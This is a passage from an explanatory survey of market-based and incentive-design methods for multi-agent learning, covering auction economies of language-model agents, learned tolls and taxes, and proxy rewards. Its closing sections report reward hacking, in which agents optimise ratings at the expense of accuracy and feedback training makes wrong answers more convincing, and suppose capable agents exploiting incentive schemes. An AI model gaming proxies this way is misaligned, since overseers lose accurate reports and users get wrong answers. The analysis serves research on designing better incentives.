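Long chains proved hard to learn in practice, partly because of a problem with ownership. Many classifiers could be active at the same time, so one that had contributed nothing could collect part of the reward just by being active at the right moment. A classifier that improved the state of the work also had no guarantee of profiting from it.

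The other problem was that these systems did not always conserve money. Suppose a fault in the rules gives the seller 2 cents when the buyer pays only 1. Two agents could then pass the same piece of work back and forth, gaining 1 cent between them on every sale without doing anything useful. In a 1987 version, Jürgen Schmidhuber required internal payments to conserve money and let agents choose their own bids.

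Eric Baum enforced both principles strictly in his Hayek machine. One agent at a time owns the whole state of the problem, and only that agent may change the state and collect any reward that results. It then sells the state to the highest bidder, so an owner that damages the state can't sell it for much. The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, so money enters only as reward from outside, and agents that trade in a circle can't get richer as a group. Agents that run out of money leave the system.

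According to Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, the price mechanism had three useful effects: the price came to estimate the future reward from using an agent, the agent with the highest estimate acted next, and a new agent could enter only if it was more useful than its direct competitors. Baum tested the machine on Blocks World, a family of puzzles about moving stacked blocks, in which it had to discover that the goal was to copy a stack. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that the machine learned to solve arbitrary problems of this kind efficiently, and more complex ones than any earlier learning algorithm had solved. However, the machine needed some simple features and rewards for intermediate progress, so Baum had supplied part of the solution.

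### Bids that equal the value of acting

Neither Holland nor Baum proved that agents pursuing their own profit would choose the best sequence of actions. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) proved that such agents can do so in a version of the market that uses second-price auctions.

The proof relies on the *optimal action value*, which is the total reward to expect if a given agent acts now and the best available agent acts at every later step. Let $r_i(s)$ be the reward that agent $i$ collects by acting in state $s$, minus its cost, and let $s'_i$ be the state it produces. The optimal action value is

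$$Q^*_i(s) = r_i(s) + \gamma \max_k Q^*_k(s'_i),$$

averaged over chance, where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the editor's value for the draft is (10 − 3) + 0 = 7 and the translator's value for the document is −2 + 7 = 5. If every agent bids its optimal action value, the highest bidder is always the agent that ought to act.

In the market that Chang and colleagues studied, the winner pays the second-highest bid and later receives the highest bid for what it produced. Its profit is

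$$r_i(s) + \gamma \max_k b_k(s'_i) - \max_{j \ne i} b_j(s),$$

where $b_k$ is agent $k$'s bid. As in other second-price auctions, an agent does best to bid what winning is worth to it, here the sum of the first two terms. If all the later agents bid their optimal action values, this sum is the agent's own optimal action value. Bidding it is therefore an equilibrium. In a task with a fixed number of steps, it is also the only equilibrium left after repeatedly ruling out dominated bids, starting from the last step.

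This market doesn't conserve money, because the seller receives the highest bid and the buyer pays only the second-highest. Suppose one editor bids 100 for the draft and the next bids 7. The first editor pays 7, so bidding 100 costs it nothing extra, but the translator receives 100. Translators will then pay up to 98 for the document. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They prevent it by giving every agent a *clone*, a second agent with the same abilities. In the equilibrium where everyone bids the optimal action value, an agent and its clone make the same bid, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal and the seller receives what the buyer pays.

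Clones also help rule out bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win instead, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the worse agent keeps winning. If the second agent bids truthfully and has a clone that does the same, the first must pay 2 whenever it wins, so it will stop bidding so high.

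Chang and colleagues tested this on a row of positions where the agents had 20 moves to reach a reward at the right end. Without clones, both rules that conserved money led to bids close to zero. When sellers received more than buyers paid, agents that moved left outbid agents that moved right, even with clones. Bids came closest to the optimal action values when there were clones and the buyer paid the seller the second-highest bid.

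### How prices resemble gradients

With enough competition, the price $p$ of a state equals the highest optimal action value, so prices obey the recursion

$$p(s) = \max_i \bigl[\, r_i(s) + \gamma\, p(s'_i) \,\bigr].$$

An agent can decide whether to take a production step without knowing the rest of the chain. It can compare the price of what it buys with the price of what it could produce, and take the step if the increase covers the step's cost.

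For goods that come in varying amounts, the resemblance is exact. If a producer turns $x$ units of input into $f(x)$ units of output and has no other costs, competition sets the price of a unit of input at

$$p_{\text{in}} = p_{\text{out}}\, f'(x).$$

Suppose one more unit of raw data yields 2 more units of clean data, and one more unit of clean data yields 3 more units of analysis, each worth 0.50 cents to the consumer. Clean data then costs 3 × 0.50 = 1.50 cents per unit, and raw data costs 2 × 1.50 = 3 cents. Each price is the derivative of the consumer's final value with respect to the amount of that good. Engineers also multiply derivatives backwards through a series of steps to compute the gradients that train a neural network. But a draft of a document either exists or doesn't, so its price measures its whole value rather than the effect of a small change.

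### A population of language-model traders

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a version of the Hayek machine from language models. All agents use the same model, which stays fixed during training, and differ only in their written instructions, which include a condition for when to act. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents whose condition is met does the next piece of work and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act collects the reward for the result. All agents pay rent from time to time, and those that run out of money leave. The system creates new agents to replace them by varying the richest agent's instructions or rewriting those of agents that failed.

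Each new agent bids slightly more than its competitors the first time it can act, which guarantees it one trial, and its bid never changes after that. The winning bid can still approach the value of what is being bid for as agents come and go. Suppose a draft is worth 7 cents and the leading editor bids 6 cents. It earns 1 cent per job and becomes rich, so the system copies it with small changes, and a copy that bids 6.10 cents takes over its work. Bids keep rising this way until a newcomer bids more than 7 cents, loses money on every job and goes bankrupt.

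Qi and colleagues prove that surviving bids settle at or just below the value of acting, but the proof assumes that an agent's payoff from winning follows a fixed pattern over time. Here the payoff includes the next agent's bid, which changes as the population changes. The researchers also tried other ways of setting bids, such as letting the language model choose them or making them proportional to wealth, as Holland had. Fixed bids worked best, which fits Baum's finding that adjustable bids can lead to speculative bubbles.

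The most prominent result comes from MATH, a collection of competition math problems. Planners, executors and verifiers, all limited to short outputs, took turns working on each problem. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, their accuracy rose from 15.9% before training to 57.0% in the best run after it. The mean after training was 43.9%, 8 points below the officially reported 51.9% for one unrestricted agent. Qi and colleagues label 57.0% as the best run in their table of ablations, which are tests that remove or change one part of a system.

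| Test and version | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, one unrestricted agent | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| MATH, original market | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| MATH, rent ten times higher | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| MATH, rewards cut to a fifth | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| MATH, rewards four times higher | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Finance, one unrestricted agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Finance, full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Finance, no auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
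| Finance, no copying of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Finance, no rewriting of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

The finance test had questions about company filings, and each agent in the market could use only one of four tools. The market's mean score was higher than the single agent's, but the test had only 20 questions, so each was worth 5 points. Removing the auction lowered the market's mean by less than one question, while removing either of the two ways of producing new agents lowered it by about four or five questions. These results suggest that replacing agents mattered more than using an auction to choose which agent acts, although payments still affected which agents survived.

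The results on Cloudcast, a programming task about moving data cheaply between cloud regions, are more convincing because the average itself was good. The market's programs cost an average of 673 over three attempts. A competing system that improves programs by repeated variation reached 930 with ten times as many rounds, and a team without a market reached 999 in the best of many separate attempts. In accelerator design, the agents searched for efficient ways to run calculations on a chip and were scored on a measure combining energy and delay, where lower is better. The market's average score was 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent on the same model.

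Qi and colleagues also added an agent with all four tools to the finance market to test whether it would take over. The system made a few copies of it early on, but by the end only one was left, while two kinds of specialist had grown to between five and eight agents each.

On science questions, descendants of a single executor made nine of the eleven successful attempts during training. The executor's instructions grew from four general points to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. As executors took over checks from verifiers, the auctions began to produce shorter chains.

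### Between one bidder and perfect clones

Clones are useful in a proof, but agents' owners have little reason to supply them. Two identical editors will both bid 7 for a draft worth 7, so the winner earns nothing and its owner has no reason to enter it. An owner that copied its own agent would compete with itself, and it will try to stop others from copying the agent. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* therefore tests markets where several agents can do the same job but differ in their costs, instructions or information.

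The first test was a network of simulated translators that earned 1 dollar for a finished translation. Translating directly from French to English cost 50 cents, while going through Spanish cost 2 cents in total. The researchers compared three auction rules, which would work as follows for the draft in the earlier example:

| Rule | Draft worth 7 to one editor and 6 to another | Draft worth 7 to the only editor |
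|---|---|---|
| Second price, with a subsidy | editor pays 6, translator receives 7, operator adds 1 | editor pays 0, translator receives 7, operator adds 7 |
| Second price, no subsidy | editor pays 6, translator receives 6 | editor pays 0, translator receives 0 |
| First price | editor pays just over 6, translator receives the same | editor pays almost 0, translator receives the same |

When each link in the network had only one translator, the network collapsed completely under the two rules without a subsidy. Agents whose buyers paid nothing went bankrupt. This left some of the agents before them with only one possible buyer, which then cut its bids too. The subsidised rule kept the network running but cost the operator as much as 88 cents at a single step.

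Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored the cheapest routes without a subsidy. Two of the four methods for training bids still did badly with two agents per link, but all of them worked with four agents per link. The researchers used the first-price rule for most of their later tests because it needs no subsidy and passes more money back than the unsubsidised second-price rule.

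The language models in these tests only carry out the tasks. A small separate program for each agent learns what a task is worth and how far below that value to bid. The best training method, mirror descent, lowers the bid a little after every win and raises it after every loss.

In the News Market test, the agents answered questions about 1,000 controversies, which were invented so that no model could know the answers in advance. Different agents could search encyclopaedia entries, journals, news or social media, and a sales agent wrote the final answer. In HotpotQA, each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it.

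| Test | One agent, small model | Market, small model | One agent, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Market, accuracy | 48.4% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| News Market, cost per task in cents | 0.035 | 0.102 | 1.060 |
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 84.8% | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| HotpotQA, cost per task in cents | 0.042 | 0.344 | 1.677 |

On News Market, the market performed nearly as well as the larger model at about a tenth of the cost. But the agents were coordinated by another model, called the assessor, as well as by prices. At each step, the assessor rated how useful each agent would be from 0 to 10, and the agents based their bids on these ratings. It was instructed to give the sales agent a very low rating until the necessary facts were available, which largely determined when the search should end. The single agent had no assessor, so the 25-point gain could come from the assessor, the market or both.

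On HotpotQA, the market had no real advantage in accuracy over a single agent on the same model and cost eight times as much, mostly because of the assessor. However, each fact-gathering agent in the market could see only one paragraph, so the market overcame a restriction that the single agent didn't have.

The results also depended on how the bids were trained. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the market scored only 40.0% on News Market, worse than the single agent. PPO compared each profit with a running average of past profits. Suppose an agent used to earn 2 cents a job, but stronger competition now leaves it half a cent. Winning now counts as a bad result because the profit is below the average, so the agent learns to bid less and starts to lose.

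PPO did work in a test on Olympiad mathematics problems, where agents bid either to improve a solution or to submit it as it stood. The market therefore paid for more work only when some agent thought it worthwhile. It reached 74.8% accuracy with an average of 0.28 improvements per problem, compared with 72.6% and 0.24 for a central model that decided when to continue. The gain in accuracy was small but statistically significant, though the central model had not been trained to make that decision.

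### How much welfare a first-price auction can lose

A first-price auction can choose the wrong producer even when several bid, as it did when the producer with the lowest costs of the three asked too much and lost the job. The price of anarchy measures how much welfare can be lost this way. It is defined here as the ratio of welfare at the worst equilibrium to the highest possible welfare, so 100% means that no welfare is lost.

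For a single first-price auction, earlier work showed that the ratio is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. This bound assumes that agents never bid more than their value, but holds for any pattern of values. If the agents' values are independent, the bound rises to $1 - 1/e^2$, or about 86%. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* derives better bounds for conditions that markets of language models may meet.

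One helpful condition is a *competitive floor*, which exists when at least two agents always value the job at no less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the average best value. Competition between them pushes the winning bid up to the floor, so welfare is at least $\alpha$ of the best possible. At least 63% of the remaining welfare also survives, which gives

$$\alpha + \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right)(1 - \alpha) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{e}.$$

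If there are always two agents worth at least half the average best value, the bound is about 82%.

If the floor sometimes fails, more competitors are needed to improve the bound, because an agent may lower its bid if it suspects that it has no serious rival. Suppose that, on at least 90% of jobs, a certain number of agents reach 90% of the average best value. With two such agents, the bound is no better than the original 63%, but it rises to about 74% with four and about 84% with sixteen.

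The bound for independent values also holds approximately when the values are nearly independent once everyone has seen the job. For example, a hard question lowers every agent's chance of success, but if all the agents can see that it is hard, only the remaining differences between them matter.

The researchers simulated auctions among 110 language models, using the models' past answers to over 30,000 questions. Welfare was 99.2% of the maximum at a typical equilibrium and 98.8% when they searched for bad equilibria. The competitive-floor bound guaranteed only 79.9%. A simple router that sent each type of question to the model best at that type achieved 89.4%. But each simulated bidder had access to its estimated chance of answering each question correctly. The models in MarketBench predicted their own success much less accurately, so a real auction might not beat a simple router by this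 much.

Smaller groups show why close competition matters. A group in which one strong model bid against three weak ones lost 5.1% of welfare at a bad equilibrium, while a similar group with two strong and two weak models lost only 0.8%.

These bounds apply to one auction at a time and don't guarantee that a chain will work. In a single auction, a low price only moves money from the seller to the buyer. A lone editor that gets an existing draft for free will still finish it, so no welfare is lost and the ratio is 100%. But in a chain, the price is the translator's income, and a translator that earns nothing may not produce another draft.

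An operator can reduce this danger by bidding too. The same study proves that if a platform enters its own model and openly bids exactly what the job is worth to it, the bound rises with that model's value. The proof covers one auction, but the idea should also help in a chain. If the operator has its own editor that needs 4 cents to finish a draft, the operator can bid 10 − 4 = 6 cents. The independent editor then has to pay slightly more than 6 cents and still makes almost 1 cent on each draft. The translator covers its cost of 2 cents, even though the operator's editor never wins.

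## Finding a payment rule by computation and learning

VCG payments and second-price auctions are proven to work under certain conditions, which many systems don't meet. Drivers crossing a city, for example, make several decisions on each trip, slow one another down at every junction and never submit a bid. A designer with no formula for such a system can simulate it, try different payments and keep the ones that raise G.

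### One search inside another

Let $w$ stand for the numbers that define a payment rule, such as the toll on each road. Each agent learns to maximise its own reward plus the payment. The designer faces the two-layer problem described earlier, but now also counts the cost of the payments:

$$\max_w \; G(\pi^*(w)) - \lambda\, \Psi(w, \pi^*(w)).$$

As before, $\pi^*(w)$ is the agents' settled behaviour. $\Psi$ is the total paid to them, and $\lambda$ is the weight the designer gives to saving money. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) uses almost this form. The problem has two levels because the designer can't evaluate a rule until the agents have finished learning under it.

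A designer can miss a good rule because agents may not respond to small changes in payment. In the earlier example of hidden effort, the search agent chose a thorough search only if a good answer earned it a bonus of at least 4 cents. If a good answer is worth 10 cents and a bad one 2, average welfare is 1.4 cents for any bonus below 4 cents and 3.4 cents for any bonus above that. A designer who tries 2 cents and then 3 sees no improvement and may conclude that bonuses don't work.

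The same rule can also lead to different values of G. The half-share rule had one equilibrium with G at 5 and another with G at 0, so a single training run can make a rule look better or worse than it is. The designer has to repeat the run and then decide whether to judge the rule by its average result or its worst.

If the designer changes the payments before the agents have adapted, the measured G partly reflects habits the agents learned under the old rule. The agents are also learning from rewards that keep changing. Mguni and colleagues point out that when the rule and the agents are updated at the same time, there is generally no guarantee that either will settle.

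### Treating the agents as a black box

The designer can choose a set of payments, train simulated agents until their behaviour settles, and only then measure the result. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the results so far and picks the next payments to try. The designer needs to know the agents' objectives, but not how G depends on the payments. Each rule tested requires a full training run.

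Mguni and colleagues tested this on road tolls, starting with Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes, each with a narrow road that takes $x/100$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it and a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If someone opens an instant shortcut between the two narrow roads, every driver takes both narrow roads and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A toll on the shortcut worth slightly more than 25 minutes restores the 65-minute trip, and nobody pays it because nobody takes the shortcut. In the simulated version, the search found a toll on the shortcut that spread the traffic out.

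The larger test used a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads based on part of London. Each agent directed a flow of traffic, such as a taxi fleet, and the planner wanted traffic to spread evenly over certain roads. After 150 rounds of choosing tolls and retraining the agents, the search had selected three roads to toll. Congestion fell and welfare rose, but Mguni and colleagues show the gain only as a curve and don't report the total tolls, so it is hard to tell how well the drivers would do if the operator kept the money.

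In another experiment, 2,000 agents chose locations, much as taxi drivers choose districts. Payments that depended on location brought the agents' distribution very close to the designer's target, but the score measured only how closely the distribution matched the target, not the cost of achieving it.

The method is limited to potential games, in which learning reliably reaches an equilibrium. Its theory also holds that small changes in the payments change the equilibrium only slightly. This is plausible for fleets that can divide their traffic in any proportion, but the search agent switches all at once at 4 cents.

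### Looking ahead to the agents' next step

A designer who knows how the agents learn can get more information from each trial. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a planner to games between two learning agents. The planner sees what both agents do and gives each one a reward or a fine of up to 3 units. It adjusts these payments by calculating how they would change the agents' next learning step, and how that step would change welfare.

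In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating agents get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. Whatever the other agent does, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises total welfare by 2. If the planner pays a bonus $b$ for cooperating, each learning step of size $\eta$ changes the agent's probability of cooperating by roughly $\eta(b-1)$, and welfare by $2\eta(b-1)$. Raising the bonus from 0.4 to 0.5 therefore counts as progress, because the agent learns to defect more slowly. A black-box search would not detect this progress, because it would use only the final outcome, and the agent ends up defecting in both cases.

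In general, the planner changes its payments in the direction

$$\sum_i \eta_i \bigl(\nabla_w \nabla_i V_i^{\,p}\bigr)^{\top} \nabla_i V,$$

where $V_i^{\,p}$ is the payment agent $i$ expects, $V$ is welfare, and $\nabla_i$ is the slope with respect to agent $i$'s policy. The first factor measures how the payments shift the agent's learning, and the second measures how much that shift raises welfare.

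Baumann and colleagues ran three games for 4,000 rounds each, then switched the planner off for another 4,000. The table gives the probability that both agents cooperate, averaged over ten training runs, and the average amount of rewards and fines per round.

| Game | No planner | With planner | After switching it off | Rewards and fines per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 0.77 |
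| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 0.41 |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.45 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare rose from 2.02 to 5.98 out of a possible 6. The planner began by paying for cooperation, then switched to fining defection once defection was rare, so the amounts fell towards zero. In the stag hunt, cooperation is already an equilibrium and the agents only needed help to reach it. At least one agent gradually returned to defecting in the other two games, where cooperation is not an equilibrium.

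These results assume that the planner can read the agents' exact expected rewards. When it had to estimate them from play, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3% and the planner handed out 3.31 units per round, more than half of the highest possible welfare. A planner that had to balance its budget, and so could only move rewards from one agent to the other, achieved 98.9% cooperation in chicken but only 69.2% in the stag hunt, where some runs failed. Moving rewards between two agents can't make cooperation more attractive to both of them.

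Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave the same foresight to the agents themselves. In their Escape Room game, one agent must give up 1 unit to pull a lever so that another can leave and earn 10. Agents that could send gifts but learned in the ordinary way succeeded only sometimes, because a gift changes the recipient's behaviour many episodes later. Agents that anticipated how their gifts would affect the recipient's learning came close to the best total of 9. In Cleanup, the orchard game from the contract experiments, one of these forward-looking agents cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair did almost as well as a single controller trained on their joint reward.

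The gifts were new rewards, not transfers, because they weren't subtracted from the reward that trained the giver's own policy, although a separate penalty discouraged large gifts. Each agent also used gifts for its own benefit, and no designer worked to raise G. When Yang and colleagues paired one of these agents with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma, the gift-giving agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. The joint reward was about −3, compared with −2 for two agents that both looked ahead. In Cleanup, the gift-giving agent eventually started to reward cleaning shots that missed, probably because its partner no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference between hits and misses.

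### A manager that learns alongside the agents

*Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives* (Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville, 2024) uses a simpler method. It trains a manager by ordinary reinforcement learning at the same time as the agents, without modelling how the agents learn.

The agents were three factories buying parts from two suppliers. One supplier charged 2 per part but could make only 100 a day, while the other charged 5 and could make 450. Half of each factory's score came from its own profit, and half depended on whether the whole supply chain shipped at least 80% of orders on time. Every factory preferred the cheap supplier, and when all of them ordered from it, deliveries ran late for everyone. The manager could pay each factory for every part it ordered, at a separate rate for each supplier. The manager's score was the sum of the factories' scores minus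 what it paid them.

Over ten training runs, the average factory score before incentives rose from 0.505 to 0.617. The incentives added only about 0.008, which is small compared with the gain. The factories bought more from the expensive supplier, and far more orders shipped on time. But the results varied more between runs with the manager than without it. Scores also dropped early in training, while the manager was paying out almost at random, and that experimentation would cost money in a live supply chain.

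Akatsuka and colleagues conclude that the method increased total profit, but their graphs show the profit part of the score falling while the on-time part rose by more. The improvement in the overall score therefore depends on the equal weights they gave to profit and punctuality.

### Computing reward schemes exactly

A simulation shows which equilibrium the agents reached, but not which others they might have reached. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, compute rewards that come with a guarantee. The designer states the goal in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens always, eventually or repeatedly.

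In their example, two robots travel back and forth between opposite corners of a small grid. Each move costs a robot 1 unit, and each arrival earns it 3. Both have two equally short routes, and if both choose the one through the same middle square, they risk colliding there on every trip. The goal is for them not to keep meeting. Each robot earns an average of 1/2 per move on either route, so outcomes that meet the goal and outcomes that don't are both equilibria. If the designer adds 1 unit to a robot's reward for the last move of each trip along one of its routes, the robot's average on that route rises to 1, and it uses that route in every equilibrium. The designer can similarly reward the second robot for using a route that avoids the first robot.

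Gutierrez and colleagues ask separately whether a budget can make the goal hold in some equilibrium and whether it can make the goal hold in every equilibrium. For the first question, their algorithm tries a reward scheme and calculates the most that each agent could secure if all the others worked against it. It then looks for a course of play that meets the goal and gives every agent at least that much. No agent would deviate from this course, because the others could then hold it to that amount.

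The calculation is demanding. With a budget of $\beta$ whole units and $m$ combinations of agent and state, the number of possible schemes is

$$\binom{\beta+m}{m}.$$

With 100 combinations and a budget of 10, there are already about 47 trillion possible schemes. For general temporal-logic goals, both questions are PSPACE-complete, so the running time of known methods can grow exponentially. For a restricted class of goals, the first question is NP-complete and the second is probably harder. The designer must also know the whole game, including every agent's rewards.

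The budget also differs from what the designer will spend, because it counts the reward listed for each agent and state once, while an agent collects that reward every time it visits the state. The first robot's scheme costs 2 by this definition, but the robot receives an extra half unit per move for as long as it runs.

### Taxes as a payment rule

The best-known attempt to learn a payment rule for a whole economy is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), which simulated agents that gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The agents differ in skill, dislike work, and value extra income less as they grow richer. A planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket and returns the revenue to the agents in equal shares, so the payments balance. One of the planner's objectives was equality multiplied by productivity.

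The researchers stabilised training by introducing changes gradually. The agents first learned with a small penalty for working and no taxes, then faced taxes set largely at random. The planner began to optimise taxes only after the agents had learned to respond to many different rates. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a later paper also called *The AI Economist*, checked the method in an economy where each agent makes a single decision. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax rates in this case, and the planner learned almost the same rates.

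In the full simulation, the 2020 planner scored 16% higher than Saez's formula on equality times productivity. In one of the 2021 settings, with four agents, the gain was 12% on that measure and 8% on a welfare measure that gives more weight to agents with low incomes. The agents learned to shift income between tax periods to pay less tax, and the planner's taxes still performed well. The formula used for comparison ignores trade and changes over time, both of which the simulation was built to include. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the assumption that agents can respond only through the actions in the model. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up, describes its simulation as a proof of concept and advises against using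 its policies in the real world.

More recent work replaces some of these trained networks with language models. *LLM Economist* (2025) applies economic design to large simulated populations of language-model agents. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), a separate language model acts as the designer. It reads what the players have written, adds rules to their instructions, and changes how many rounds of messages they exchange or who can talk to whom. It can't yet change the payoffs, which the researchers leave to future work. A language model could replace Bayesian optimisation for proposing payments, but the agents would still have to adapt to each proposal before G is measured.

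### A rule chosen by vote

In the AI Economist, a designer must choose the measure of welfare. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) lets the participants decide instead, by making G the number of votes a rule receives.

Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player had 10 coins and the other three all had the same number as each other, from 2 to 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among them. Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others, who have 2 coins each, put in both. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and three standard rules divide it as follows. The last column gives the learned rule's share of players' votes against each standard rule.

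| Standard rule | Richer player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.40 | 4.40 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.00 | 3.20 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.51 | 5.03 | 54.5% |

Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, the second rule preserves the initial inequality, and the third gives the richer player little reason to contribute.

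To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier participants played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these imitators. They tested the rule on new people and used the resulting data to improve the imitators. The final rule based payments mainly on the fraction of their coins that people contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It won 63.3% of votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote.

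Its lead over the third standard rule was small and disappeared when the other players had only 2 coins each. A majority can also vote for a rule that mistreats a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective.

### From simulated agents to people

Koster and colleagues also directly tested whether the simulated players need to resemble people, by training a second rule in the same way on simulated players that learned to maximise their own earnings. When initial wealth was unequal, this rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. Real people in the richer position soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 57.2% of all participants preferred the rule trained on simulated players that imitated people. When everyone started with the same number of coins, neither rule had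 a reliable lead, so self-interested learners were an adequate substitute for people only in that game.

The AI Economist's advantage also shrank when people replaced the simulated agents. In simulation, the 2020 tax policy had scored 16% higher than Saez's formula on equality times productivity. In a trial with paid online workers, the two scored about the same on that measure, though the policy scored higher on the welfare measure that favours people with low incomes. Matching an established formula is still a respectable result, because the researchers had not retuned the policy for people.

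Imitating people won't help when the agents are programs more capable than those in the simulation. Akatsuka and colleagues warn that cleverer agents might exploit the manager they trained only with simple learners. The planner in the prisoner's dilemma has the same weakness. A bonus just above 1 is enough to make a simple learner cooperate, but an agent that understood how the planner adjusts its payments could keep defecting until the bonus reached the limit of 3.

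A capable agent may also find actions that the simulation left out. The supply-chain manager pays for parts when a factory orders them, and the simulated factories couldn't cancel orders. A real factory that could might order from the expensive supplier, collect the incentive and then cancel. More training in the same simulation would never reveal this, so the designer needs to test the rule with agents that can do things the simulated ones couldn't.

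## When the reward omits part of what people want

Every method of finding a payment rule raises G as written, so none of them can fix a G that omits part of what people want.

The question-answering service's G could be incomplete for three reasons. The service may use consumers' ratings as a proxy for accuracy, as in the earlier example. It may count answers but be unable to measure how carefully the agents check them. Or an answer may satisfy the consumer who pays for it but hurt somebody else, for example by repeating a false rumour.

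### Ratings in place of accuracy

Designers use stand-in measures, or *proxies*, when the real aim is hard to observe. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers train language models on proxies because people's true preferences are expensive to collect and noisy, and because qualities such as truthfulness have no simple formula.

A proxy can work well at first and then fail. Suppose an agent has 10 minutes for each answer. A minute of fact-checking adds 1 point to accuracy and 1 point to the rating, while a minute of polishing the prose adds 2 points to the rating and nothing to accuracy. An untrained agent checks for 2 minutes, polishes for 2 and wastes the other 6, so accuracy is 2 and the rating is 6. In training, the agent first learns to use the wasted time, and with 5 minutes on each task, accuracy rises to 5 and the rating to 15. Further training moves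 the checking time into polishing, which raises the rating to 20 and lowers accuracy to zero. A designer who watches only the rating sees improvement throughout.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone tries to raise it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the gap between the proxy and the aim widens as optimisation gets stronger, whatever the agent intends. Optimising for human ratings has a similar effect. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing without making answers more correct.

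### Paying by the answer

Rewarding agents for the number of answers they write can draw effort away from work that nobody measures, even when the count is accurate. Suppose an agent can write 30 unchecked answers in an hour, 60% of them right, or write and check 20 answers, 95% of them right. A right answer is worth 10 cents to the consumer, and a wrong one does 10 cents of damage. An hour with checking produces 19 right answers and 1 wrong one, for a net value of 180 cents, while an hour without checking produces 18 right and 12 wrong, for a net value of 60 cents.

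Any payment per answer favours the hasty method, because an agent that skips checking gives 30 answers in the time a careful one gives 20. With a flat hourly wage, the agent earns the same either way and has no reason to ignore an instruction to check.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. In their model, an agent divides its effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The burden on the agent depends only on its total effort, so any bonus for the measured task would draw all of its effort there. If the job is worthless when the agent neglects the unmeasured task, the best pay is a fixed wage, since the agent will do some work without a bonus. This result holds even for an agent that doesn't mind risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk.

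Weak pay can be better than a flat wage if the agent has another reason to check. Suppose its training makes it willing to give up to 20 cents an hour to follow the instruction. Each hour costs 30 cents to run, and the wage covers only the first of two possible hours.

| Payment per answer | Hours worked | Right answers | Wrong answers | Worth minus running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 19 | 1 | 150 |
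| 1.75 cents | 2 | 38 | 2 | 300 |
| 3 cents | 2 | 36 | 24 | 60 |

At 1.75 cents per answer, the agent earns enough to work the second hour, and it keeps checking because skipping the checks would earn it only 17.50 cents more per hour. At 3 cents, skipping them would earn it 30 cents more per hour, so it stops checking. The service then gets 20 more answers, but the combined net worth of all the answers falls by four fifths.

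For an agent that doesn't mind risk and can shift its effort gradually, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task reduces to

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

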